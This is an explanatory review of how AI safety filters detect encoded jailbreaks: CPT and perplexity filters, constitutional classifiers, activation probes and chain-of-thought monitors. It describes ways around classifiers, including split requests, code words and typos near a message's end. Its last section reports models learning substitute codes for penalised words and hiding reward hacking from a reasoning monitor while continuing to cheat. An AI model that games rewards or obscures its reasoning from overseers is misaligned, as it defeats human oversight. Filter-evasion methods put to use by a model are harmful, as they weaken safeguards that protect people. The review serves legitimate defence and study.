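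The filter worked on texts as short as about three tokens. This helps when a user hides a short encoded passage inside a long plain message, which keeps the overall CPT high. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking a sliding window of, for example, five tokens. They demonstrate this on one message but give no false positive rate for the sliding-window method. A message of 500 tokens contains 496 such windows, and a single unusual name could push one of them below the threshold.

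### Perplexity filtering

An older test measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text *x* of *t* tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(*x*) = exp(−(1/*t*) · Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

where the sum runs over all the tokens. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is 1/√0.01 = 10. This is the same as if the model had been choosing between ten equally likely tokens each time.

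Researchers proposed perplexity filters in 2023 against a different kind of attack, in which a program searches for a string of gibberish that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 of these prompts, and nearly 90% scored above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. High scores were typical of short phrases containing code, mathematics, misspellings or foreign words.

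Because the attacks were long and the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity were mostly very short, a classifier that used both perplexity and length did much better than one that used perplexity alone. It still missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. Alon and Kamfonas left ciphers for later work.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, caught nearly all the gibberish with a similar filter. The filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked the text ten tokens at a time. The researchers called losing one in ten harmless requests "untenable" and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

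Zychlinski and Kainan compared the two tests using three small models with 0.27 to 1.7 billion parameters. The perplexities of plain and encoded prompts overlapped, and the two groups separated clearly only when CPT was added. One likely reason is that some encodings are easy to predict. Binary text, for example, contains only zeros, ones and spaces. They report no error rates for perplexity, so the size of CPT's advantage is unknown, but CPT needs less compute because it does not require running a model.

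### What the tests flag wrongly and what they miss

Perplexity is very sensitive to typos in short texts. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that, under GPT-2, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" has a perplexity of 1,045. The extra letter would take a harmless review past the threshold of about 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas.

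CPT hardly changes. If each word is one token, the correct sentence has a CPT of 17 / 4 = 4.25. If the extra "d" becomes a separate token, the misspelled sentence has a CPT of 18 / 5 = 3.6, which is still well above the thresholds in the table. CPT is therefore less likely to flag innocent typos, but for the same reason it will miss a harmful request in which only the keyword is misspelled.

Both tests are likely to flag harmless text made of rare strings. Programmers paste in serial numbers, encoded images and commit hashes, which are 40-character codes that identify versions of a program. A chemist may write "2-acetoxybenzoic acid", the systematic name of aspirin, which a tokenizer will probably cut into many short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan did not measure false positives on such text.

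They found that CPT fails on plain Chinese and Arabic, which tokenizers encode with few characters per token. A CPT threshold of 2.69 would also flag almost every Tamil message, because Qwen 3's tokenizer splits Tamil nearly into single characters.

They fix this by adding a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which was built mainly for English. It often splits a Chinese character into several tokens, each holding only some of the character's bytes. When a program decodes these tokens one at a time, each produces at least one meaningless character. The Chinese for "How are you?" has three characters and takes six GPT-2 tokens, so decoding the tokens separately produces at least six characters, twice the original length. For English, including encoded English, the two lengths are equal. A ratio of decoded length to original length above 1 therefore identifies text in another script, and the filter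 can exempt it from the CPT threshold.

The exemption prevents false alarms but also leaves encoded Chinese or Arabic unchecked. It also doesn't help with languages that use the Latin alphabet but have fewer characters per token than English. An operator would have to measure these languages separately and perhaps set a threshold for each.

Neither test can detect a hidden meaning in ordinary words. If two people have agreed that "umbrella" stands for something else, "bring two umbrellas on Friday" still has the CPT and perplexity of an ordinary English sentence. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, ran a perplexity filter on 100 jailbreaks written in fluent language, such as role-play prompts. The filter flagged none of them at any of the five thresholds tested.

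### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds excellent, but its cost depends on how much harmless traffic there is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service handles 10 million exchanges and that 100 of them are both harmful and encoded. A filter that catches 90% of these raises 90 true alarms. If it also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 exchanges, it raises about 10,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

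90 / (90 + 10,000) = 0.9%

so a reviewer would go through about 112 alarms to find one harmful exchange. Catching all 100 would raise the precision only to 1%. The false positive rate matters far more, as the table shows for the same invented service. Its first two rows use the rates inferred above for CPT-Filtering.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
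| 1.2% | 90 | 120,000 | 0.07% |
| 0.4% | 90 | 40,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

A better detector of encoded text would not necessarily reduce false alarms. If there are 10 million harmless exchanges and one in a thousand contains a hash or an encoded file, a perfect detector would still flag 10,000 of them. To flag fewer, the filter has to determine what the text means or use other evidence about the exchange.

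Precision is much higher where harm is more common. Suppose the same filter checks 10,000 exchanges from users who have already broken the rules, and 50 of these are harmful and encoded. It would raise 45 true alarms and about 10 false ones, a precision of 82%. Consistent with this reasoning, Anthropic says in *Our Approach to User Safety* that it may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its rules.

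### Harmless messages in code

*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) describes an April 2026 test in which the programming writer Al Sweigart sent several chatbots a greeting in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places. The message asked the model to call the writer Christopher if it could understand the text. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek decoded it and replied using the name. Claude Opus 4.6's safety filters paused the chat and displayed a notice that they occasionally pause normal, safe chats. Sweigart then switched to the older Sonnet 4, which would not respond either.

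The cipher probably triggered the filters, since nothing in the greeting is dangerous. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, which the pause notice links to, says the filters screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It warns that Base64, commit hashes and hexadecimal strings can trigger them by resembling attempts at obfuscation. One blocked greeting does not show how often this happens. The other chatbots' replies do not prove that those companies have better filters, because they may have had no filter that checks for ciphers.

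Other guards hardly react to encoding. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the open guard models Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones about the same topics. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful requests in any true cipher, and there was little sign that either blocks text merely for looking encoded. Both would probably have let Sweigart's greeting through, along with nearly any harmful request in the same cipher.

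As with Granite Guardian, WildGuard's block rate means little without a comparison on harmless text. When Zhang and colleagues added combining marks, such as accents, to the 100 harmful requests, WildGuard blocked 25 of them. But it also blocked 45 of the harmless requests in plain text, and 44 when the attack's introductory text was added without combining marks. It blocked harmless requests more often than disguised harmful ones, so it was not detecting the harm.

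*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs risky encoded requests with harmless ones of the same form in its examples. The harmless ones include "Hello World" in Base64, a question about why spaces appear as "%20" in web addresses, and a customer asking about order A7B3D. A guard that had learned to block anything unusual would wrongly block these.

### Blocking, decoding and escalating

Blocking everything that looks encoded is simple and works even on new ciphers, but it also blocks legitimate requests. Anthropic advises legitimate users to avoid text that looks encoded or to explain in the message why it is there. For developers, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* recommends detecting blocked requests, retrying them automatically with Sonnet 4, and keeping a log to find patterns in the false alarms. A program that reviews code changes can hardly avoid commit hashes, so retrying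 with Sonnet 4 is more useful to its developer than the advice to leave them out.

Blocking makes more sense for a chatbot with a narrow purpose, whose users have little reason to send encoded text. But even a toll-road company's customers, who may never need Base64, send number plates and account numbers, which a filter with a five-token window could easily flag.

The second option is to decode the text and check the result. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built such a system, *DecipherGuard*, with a toll-road operator. It first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the prompt is in Zulu, which jailbreakers have used because safety training covers it poorly, and translates it if so. Otherwise it tries the possible letter shifts until a language detector recognises English. The result then goes to Llama Guard 3 8B, which they had trained further on 940 jailbreaks.

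Llama Guard alone caught 2.6% of harmful requests in Base64 and 4.8% of those in a Caesar cipher, while the full system caught 98.7% and 84.9%, respectively. The decoding steps added about 38 milliseconds to a check that took 333 milliseconds, and nearly all of the added time went to trying letter shifts.

The extra training contributed to these gains along with the decoder. Llama Guard alone caught 57.7% of jailbreaks across all ten kinds in the study. Adding only the decoder raised this to 76.2%, adding only the extra training raised it to 92.3%, and adding both raised it to 94.1%. Three of the ten kinds were Base64, Caesar and Zulu. To reach 92.3% overall without decoding, the trained guard must have caught at least about 74% of these three kinds, even if it caught every jailbreak of the other seven. It may have learned that encoded text is unsafe, because all 940 training examples were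 labelled unsafe. The safe prompts in the study were ordinary instructions, so the study did not test whether the guard would also block a harmless greeting in Base64.

A decoder can clear harmless text as well as expose harmful text. If a Base64 string decodes to "Hello World", the guard can let it through. But the decoder handles only the encodings its developers included, and it can mistake plain text for encoded text. "Umbrella", for example, is a valid Base64 string that decodes to six meaningless bytes, so the system should keep the original whenever decoding does not produce readable text.

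The third option is to escalate suspicious exchanges. A fast test such as CPT selects them, and a slower, more capable check decides what to do with them. In the hypothetical service above, the fast test passes on 90 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the second check catches 90% of the harmful exchanges that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, 81 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. Precision rises from 0.9% to 45%, and the slower check runs on only about 0.1% of the traffic.

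The calculation assumes that the second check does not make the same mistakes as the first. If it also treats strange-looking text as evidence of harm, it will confirm many of the false alarms. The second check also cannot recover anything the first missed, such as the misspelled keyword in an otherwise normal sentence. If people reviewed these alarms instead, they would have to read about 10,000 exchanges. Alon and Kamfonas warn of alarm fatigue, in which frequent false alarms make people less likely to respond to real ones.

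## Classifiers that read the whole exchange, and probes inside the model

Passing suspicious text to a slower check helps only if that check can interpret the text. Anthropic has described two generations of a filter meant to do this, aimed mainly at requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained the first, from January 2025, on examples that included altered text. The second, from January 2026, reads each reply together with its prompt and uses an activation probe to select exchanges for closer inspection.

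### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of topics to block and topics to allow. The version for chemical weapons lists buying restricted chemicals as a topic to block and explaining high-school chemistry as a topic to allow. Listing the allowed topics matters because dangerous and ordinary chemistry share much of their vocabulary.

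A language model without refusal training then wrote requests and replies on all these topics. Sharma and colleagues multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. They also had a model invent new attacks. They withhold some details for security, but Anthropic's 2026 paper mentions that the filters for incoming prompts are trained to block ciphers.

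The training set contained altered harmless examples as well as altered harmful ones, so alteration alone did not predict the label. The one exception was that the filter for incoming prompts also learned to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, whatever the topic. This kind of training may explain why Claude's filters paused a chat over a harmless greeting in a Caesar cipher.

The finished system had two classifiers. The input classifier read the prompt before the model answered. The output classifier read only the reply and, after each token, estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the reply. In a test on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, the system stopped the reply only after harmful content had appeared in 1.17% of cases.

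### Results and costs in 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by red teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developers can fix it. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. It is more worrying than a prompt that happens to work once, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

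The participants tried to get the protected model to answer ten questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, and none of their 113 reports answered all ten with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Some participants tried encodings, but the most successful reports relied on harmless-sounding paraphrases, or on very long replies that scored well with the automatic grader without being especially useful.

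The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it unusable as a product. A second version, trained with a longer list of harmless topics, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the red teamers had attacked the prototype, so their thousands of hours of work provide little evidence of how robust the deployable version is.

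### Two weaknesses and the exchange classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found two ways around the pair of classifiers. In the first, an attacker splits a harmful request into pieces spread through a longer text. Each piece looks harmless to the input classifier, but the model puts them together. In the second, the model replies in terms that make sense only to someone who has seen the prompt. For example, if the prompt establishes that "umbrella" stands for a dangerous chemical, the reply looks to the output classifier as if it is about umbrellas.

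These methods also made the model less capable, an effect called the jailbreak tax. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack of this type and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found this only slightly reassuring, because the large difference between the two scores suggested that attackers could find variants that reduce capability less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt, then reads the prompt and reply together as the reply is generated. It can connect the word "umbrella" in the reply with its definition in the prompt. It can also catch a scattered request that it missed in the prompt, because the model often reassembles the request at the start of its reply, in a form that resembles ciphers the classifier can already detect. The researchers needed no new training for this change. They took an input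 classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and gave it the reply as well as the prompt.

An attack counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Red teamers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries against the older design (0.019 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (0.009 per thousand). The exchange classifier therefore failed about half as often.

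The comparison is weak because there were so few failures. If the two designs were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. The attack times also favour the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

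The better argument for the exchange classifier may be that a filter cannot interpret a code without the key. But the design cost 50% more to run than the old pair, because a larger model had to read every reply.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most exchanges are about cooking, homework or code, and a weak classifier can clear them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade in which a small exchange classifier read everything and a stronger one, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, read only what the first had flagged. The first stage could not refuse anything by itself, so they could set its threshold low enough to flag nearly every attack in their internal test sets. It sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

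The first classifier cost about a third as much as the second. If the second costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units

per exchange, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Overall, the cascade was 5.4 times cheaper than the original exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software, since replacing the second-stage classifier alone cut its cost to a third.

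Robustness stayed about the same. Red teamers found five serious failures in 569,000 queries, or 0.009 per thousand. Most of the remaining compute went to the check that was meant to use little of it, which still had to run a separate language model on every exchange.

### How the activation probe works

A probe avoids this expense by reusing numbers that the chat model has already computed. At each token *t*, Cunningham and colleagues collect the activations from all of the model's layers into one long list, ψ*ₜ*. The probe then works like the toy spam filter, with a learned weight for each activation instead of each word. *W* is the list of weights and *b* is the bias:

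*zₜ* = *W*·ψ*ₜ* + *b*

The score becomes a probability by the same formula as in that filter. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the calculation would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion to run even a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

**Averaging over a sliding window.** Scores for single tokens are noisy, and one spike would be enough to block a harmless reply. During training, the probe therefore uses the average score of the latest 16 tokens:

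*z̄ₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ₋₁* + … + *zₜ₋₁₅*)/16

Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −2. The last token alone would give a probability of harm of 0.9997, but the average of all 16 is −1.375, which gives 0.20. A harmful passage should score high for many tokens in a row. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In deployment, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

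**Weighting the loss.** The training examples have one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful later. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring the paragraph as harmless in one exchange and for scoring it as harmful in the other, and would push it towards a meaningless 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each position a weight that grows with its score:

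*wₜ* = exp(*z̄ₜ*/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄ₛ*/τ)

The sum runs over all positions *s*, and τ, which the paper sets to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The loss for the exchange is the weighted sum of the errors at each position.

For example, if three positions have average scores of −4, −4 and 3, the third receives 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.06, even though the probe rated the first two positions as harmless. Equal weights would give a loss of 2.7. If the exchange is harmless, the same scores produce a loss of 3.0, because the probe wrongly gave the third position a high score. This weighting matches how the filter works in practice, where a single alarm ends the reply.

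The researchers tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The averaging and the weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it further. When the probe used all layers, 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and probes that used fewer layers did worse. The best probe nearly matched the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

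### Combining the probe with a classifier

A second check adds most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers ranked the red-teaming exchanges, and the probe agreed less with the Haiku-based classifier than another external classifier did. Fewer attacks succeeded when they averaged the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier than when they used either alone or averaged two external classifiers. They tuned the weights on the same data they used for testing, which makes the results look a little better than they should, but equal weights worked almost as well.

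Google has found a similar arrangement useful for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and consults a language model when the score is in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than sending it every prompt, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

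### Can a probe see through an encoding?

A probe might be able to rely on the chat model's own decoding. If the model gives a useful answer to an encoded request, it must have represented the request's meaning somewhere, perhaps in much the same form as for a plain request. The success of Anthropic's probe does not establish this hypothesis, because the red-teaming data mixed many kinds of attack.

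He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tested a probe on text written in five ciphers that work on single characters. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random harmful text a higher score than a random harmless one, so 50% means guessing. Llama-3.1-8B could not read the ciphers, and a probe on its activations scored only about 60%. They then trained the model to use the ciphers and attached the same probe unchanged. Its AUROC rose to as much as 98.85%, close to the 99.90% it reached on plain text.

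That is good evidence for the hypothesis. The probe began to work when the model learned to read the text, as expected if the probe detects meaning. Its low score beforehand suggests that it was not simply reacting to the presence of a cipher. But a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at the very low false positive rates that a large service needs.

Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) ran the second test in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. To study the risk that customers use a company's training service to teach a model a cipher, they trained copies of Llama-3.1-70B on seven ciphers. Their probe detected 96.8% to 100% of harmful requests in each cipher, including three it wasn't trained on. OpenAI's moderation filter, which reads the text, caught at most 0.2%.

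These figures are less convincing than they look because the benchmark has no harmless messages in cipher. Its harmless prompts are in plain text and go to models that never learned a cipher, so a probe could have scored just as well on the seven ciphers by recognising only that the text was encoded or that the model was cipher-trained. Youstra and colleagues also found that a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers and improved sharply once they added a single family of ciphers to its training. The improvement could mean that the probe had learned a more general idea of harm or had learned to spot ciphers.

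It also seems to conflict with the easy transfer that He and colleagues reported. This may be because they trained some of their probes on exchanges that already contained obfuscated text.

Both tests used models trained extensively on the ciphers. Neither covered the harder and probably more common case, in which the user explains a cipher in the prompt and the model only partly decodes it. The complex ciphers that got past Anthropic's deployed classifier in more than half of cases were also only partly legible to the model.

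### How typos can hide a request from a probe

A probe can miss a malicious message that the model it monitors still understands. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe to recognise malicious prompts from Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the user's message. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 97.4% of them, and 85.4% after the researchers added an average of 3.3 small typos per message, mostly near the end. In a separate check of three chat models, typos rarely changed how the models interpreted the request, even when the typos were much heavier.

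The cause is where the probe reads. A typo greatly changes the activations at the damaged token, but the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so a probe that reads only the last token is very sensitive to typos near that token. Replacing the probe with a more complex classifier at the same position did not help.

Reading more tokens helped, though not in every case. The table shows how far each kind of probe's detection rate fell, in percentage points, when the typos were near the end and when they affected every second word.

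| What the probe reads | Typos near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, with learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging over the whole message dilutes a few errors at the end, but not errors spread throughout it. Probes that can favour the undamaged or most informative tokens are less affected. Anthropic's 16-token window should give some protection against isolated typos for the same reason, although nobody has published this test on it.

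David and colleagues made the probe that reads one token more robust to typos. They add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the activations at the end of that text, where most of the disturbance from the typos has faded, and discard the text before the model answers. Typos then lower the probe's performance by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 when the researchers trained the original probe on misspelled examples. They tested this only with typos near the end of the message.

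Unfamiliar material was a bigger problem than typos. When the researchers tested their probes on prompts from a dataset they had left out of training, AUROC fell from 99.8% to between 81% and 92%, even without typos. Thresholds have the same problem. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a threshold that blocked about 1% of ordinary instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in another collection.

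Kramár and colleagues saw large failures when they moved from short prompts to very long ones. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks placed inside long stretches of code, because a few harmful sentences hardly affected the average. A probe that used the highest-scoring window of ten tokens missed only 3% of them, but it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of those. A probe used as a first stage can therefore let through attacks that a larger model in the second stage would have caught.

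Selecting the highest scores can also cause false alarms. He and colleagues found that Anthropic's weighted loss lets a few technical terms dominate the decision, so a harmless conversation between biologists can trigger an alarm. Their own probe requires eight windows to support the verdict together. This improved detection at low false positive rates, but long technical conversations still caused false alarms.

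### The final system

Anthropic's final design puts the probe first. It reads every exchange as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

The probe requires almost no computation, so the computation per exchange in the earlier calculation falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, roughly an eighth. That agrees with the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. The final system uses about one-fortieth of the computation of the first exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

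The table compares the four systems, with cost relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Relative cost (%) | Serious failures | Red-teaming queries | Failures per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
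| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic during a month-long trial in December 2025. Most of those exchanges were presumably harmless, since real attacks are rare. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the table suggests a smaller improvement, because their own version of the older design refused 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The final system's clearest advantage is that it costs less to run.

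Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious failure and no universal jailbreak. This is not enough to show that the system is more robust than the cascade, because at the cascade's failure rate they would have found between one and two serious failures on average in the same time.

The cascade's history is also a reason for caution. As with the final system, participants in the cascade's bounty programme found no jailbreak that answered every question in full detail. But a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system received about a third as many queries in its own programme as the cascade had.

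## How penalising words in a model's reasoning teaches it to replace them

The filters and probes described so far mostly guard against people who alter text. A chain-of-thought monitor reads the reasoning that a model writes for its own use, and a developer can accidentally make that reasoning harder to monitor. If training penalises certain words in it, the model may keep reasoning the same way but use other words.

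### Why a developer might penalise words

Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. When only the final answer affects the reward, the reasoning can contain anything that helps the model reach that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can include an intention to misbehave that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Some models have written "Let's hack" before reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task to get a high reward.

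Developers still have reasons to grade the reasoning itself. Customers who can see it may object to offensive or alarming passages, and so may regulators. A developer may also want shorter reasoning, or may penalise a model's plans to cheat in the hope of stopping the cheating. But if cheating still earns a high reward, the model does best by cheating without writing about it.

### A reward with a list of forbidden strings

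Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, tested what happens when a model needs the penalised words to solve its task. Their reward is

*r* = *r*(task) − *p*(CoT)

where *r*(task) rewards a correct answer and *p*(CoT) is a penalty for forbidden strings in the chain of thought. In the arithmetic experiment, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. The penalty for *n* forbidden strings was 1 − e^(−0.2*n*), with strings added to the list later counting slightly less.

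A correct answer that used five forbidden strings therefore earned 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. The model could avoid the penalty by not reasoning, but then it would usually get the answer wrong, and the researchers deducted another 2 points from any reply of 30 tokens or fewer. Only a model that kept its reasoning and replaced the forbidden strings could earn the full 1. Removing the last few strings also raised the score the most. Going from one to none added 0.18, while going from ten to nine added 0.03.

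### Multiplication and coin flips

In the arithmetic task, the small chat model Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct had to multiply two numbers, such as 234 and 789, and needed to write out the intermediate steps to get the answer right. When Skaf and colleagues penalised only "*", the model learned to write "times" instead. When they also penalised "times" and several other words, it switched to a typesetting command that prints a multiplication dot. For the last run, they asked a language model for synonyms and penalised about 70 strings, but Qwen found a Unicode lookalike of the asterisk that was not on the list. This run took less than two hours on two graphics processors.

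A filter that mapped lookalike characters before checking would probably have caught the last replacement, and a person would have understood all three. Each replacement was also close in meaning to the original symbol.

The coin task produced more arbitrary codes. The prompt gave a coin's starting side and whether each later flip landed on the same side as the one before, and the model had to name the final side. Skaf and colleagues penalised "Heads" and "Tails", then "Head" and "Tail", and finally "H" and "T". In one run the model wrote "R" for heads and "L" for tails, and in others it used different pairs of letters.

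To test whether the model used these letters to reach its answer, the researchers wrote the start of its reasoning. The model normally answered 98% of 320 problems correctly, and it did equally well when they supplied only the label for the first flip. When they added "R" after the label in every problem, accuracy fell to 56%, and with "L" it fell to 55%. The model continued from the supplied letter as if it were correct. A fixed letter is wrong about half the time, so accuracy should be close to 50% if the model computes its answer from the letters.

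Only one of the three main runs found such a code within six hours, although the researchers had adjusted the training to encourage exploration. The model learned faster when a prompt suggested a code, or when the researchers added ready-made coded solutions to the training batches. The obstacle seems to have been discovering the first code, because once one appeared, training quickly reinforced it.

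### Names outside the training set

The third experiment used stories about what the characters know and believe. Skaf and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about these stories and penalised it for writing the characters' names in its reasoning. They then tested it on stories that included names that had not appeared in training.

In both sets of stories, the model used fewer names and almost immediately began using substitutes, including initials, nicknames, general nouns and Chinese. Task performance dropped when the model had nearly stopped using names and recovered as the substitutes spread. The model had evidently learned a general habit of avoiding names, since it could not have memorised a replacement for a name it had never seen.

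It is less clear whether all of these substitutes worked as a code. The researchers did not report a test like the one with the coin letters, and the model could answer many of the questions before the training began. Some of the sample reasoning just looks confused. In one case, the model decided that a name in the question was a typo and reasoned about a different character.

In an early version of the experiment, an unrelated instruction affected the result. The prompt asked for answers in lowercase, and the model began to write the characters' names in lowercase too, which was enough to avoid the penalty. Skaf and colleagues removed the formatting instructions from later prompts.

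Current models rarely control their reasoning this well just because a prompt asks them to. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes tests with instructions such as avoiding certain keywords in the reasoning or writing it in lowercase. The largest version, Sol, followed the instruction in 1.3% of chains of thought about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Skaf and colleagues used much shorter reasoning and easier tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that penalising words in training changes a model's reasoning more effectively than prompting it to avoid them.

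### Steganography or encoded reasoning

Skaf and colleagues call the learned codes steganographic. Under their definition, reasoning is steganographic if a given monitor does not detect it and the model uses the specific tokens to solve the task. Writing "times" meets this definition when the monitor looks only for "*".

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reserves the term "steganographic" for reasoning that looks as if it is about something else. It classes the results of Skaf and colleagues as encoded reasoning, because the model did not try to make its text look innocent. This classification is more useful to someone designing a monitor, because a chain of thought full of "R" and "L" still looks like a record of coin flips, and a language model reading it together with the problem could probably work out the code.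 Skaf and colleagues' experiments show that a 3-billion-parameter model can learn to get around a list of penalised strings, but not that a larger model would learn a code that a capable monitor cannot read, or that a model can reason inside innocent-looking text.

### When the monitor is a language model

A monitor that understands synonyms would have caught "times", but training against such a monitor causes a different problem. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as the monitor. According to Skaf and colleagues, this line of work found that penalising reasoning about reward hacking made that reasoning disappear while the hacking continued. Schulz and colleagues say that Baker and colleagues did not show that the model had needed the suppressed reasoning to compute anything.

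A model that multiplies large numbers has to write out the steps, so if a symbol is banned, it uses a replacement that a better monitor can learn to interpret. But a model that cheats on a simple test may not need to mention cheating. If training removes the mention, no monitor can recover it from the reasoning.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, observed this in a coding task modelled on one from Baker and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote short programs that should pass three tests, two of which it could see. Its reward depended only on those two, so it could cheat by writing code that returned their expected answers. The researchers had first shown it examples of such cheating. They also rewarded reasoning that a monitor, another copy of the original model, judged to be honest.

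The model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then it learned to keep the cheating out of its reasoning and resumed cheating. The reasoning remained easy to read, and another language model rated its legibility 4 out of 4 on average. A test for strange text, such as characters per token, would therefore not help here.

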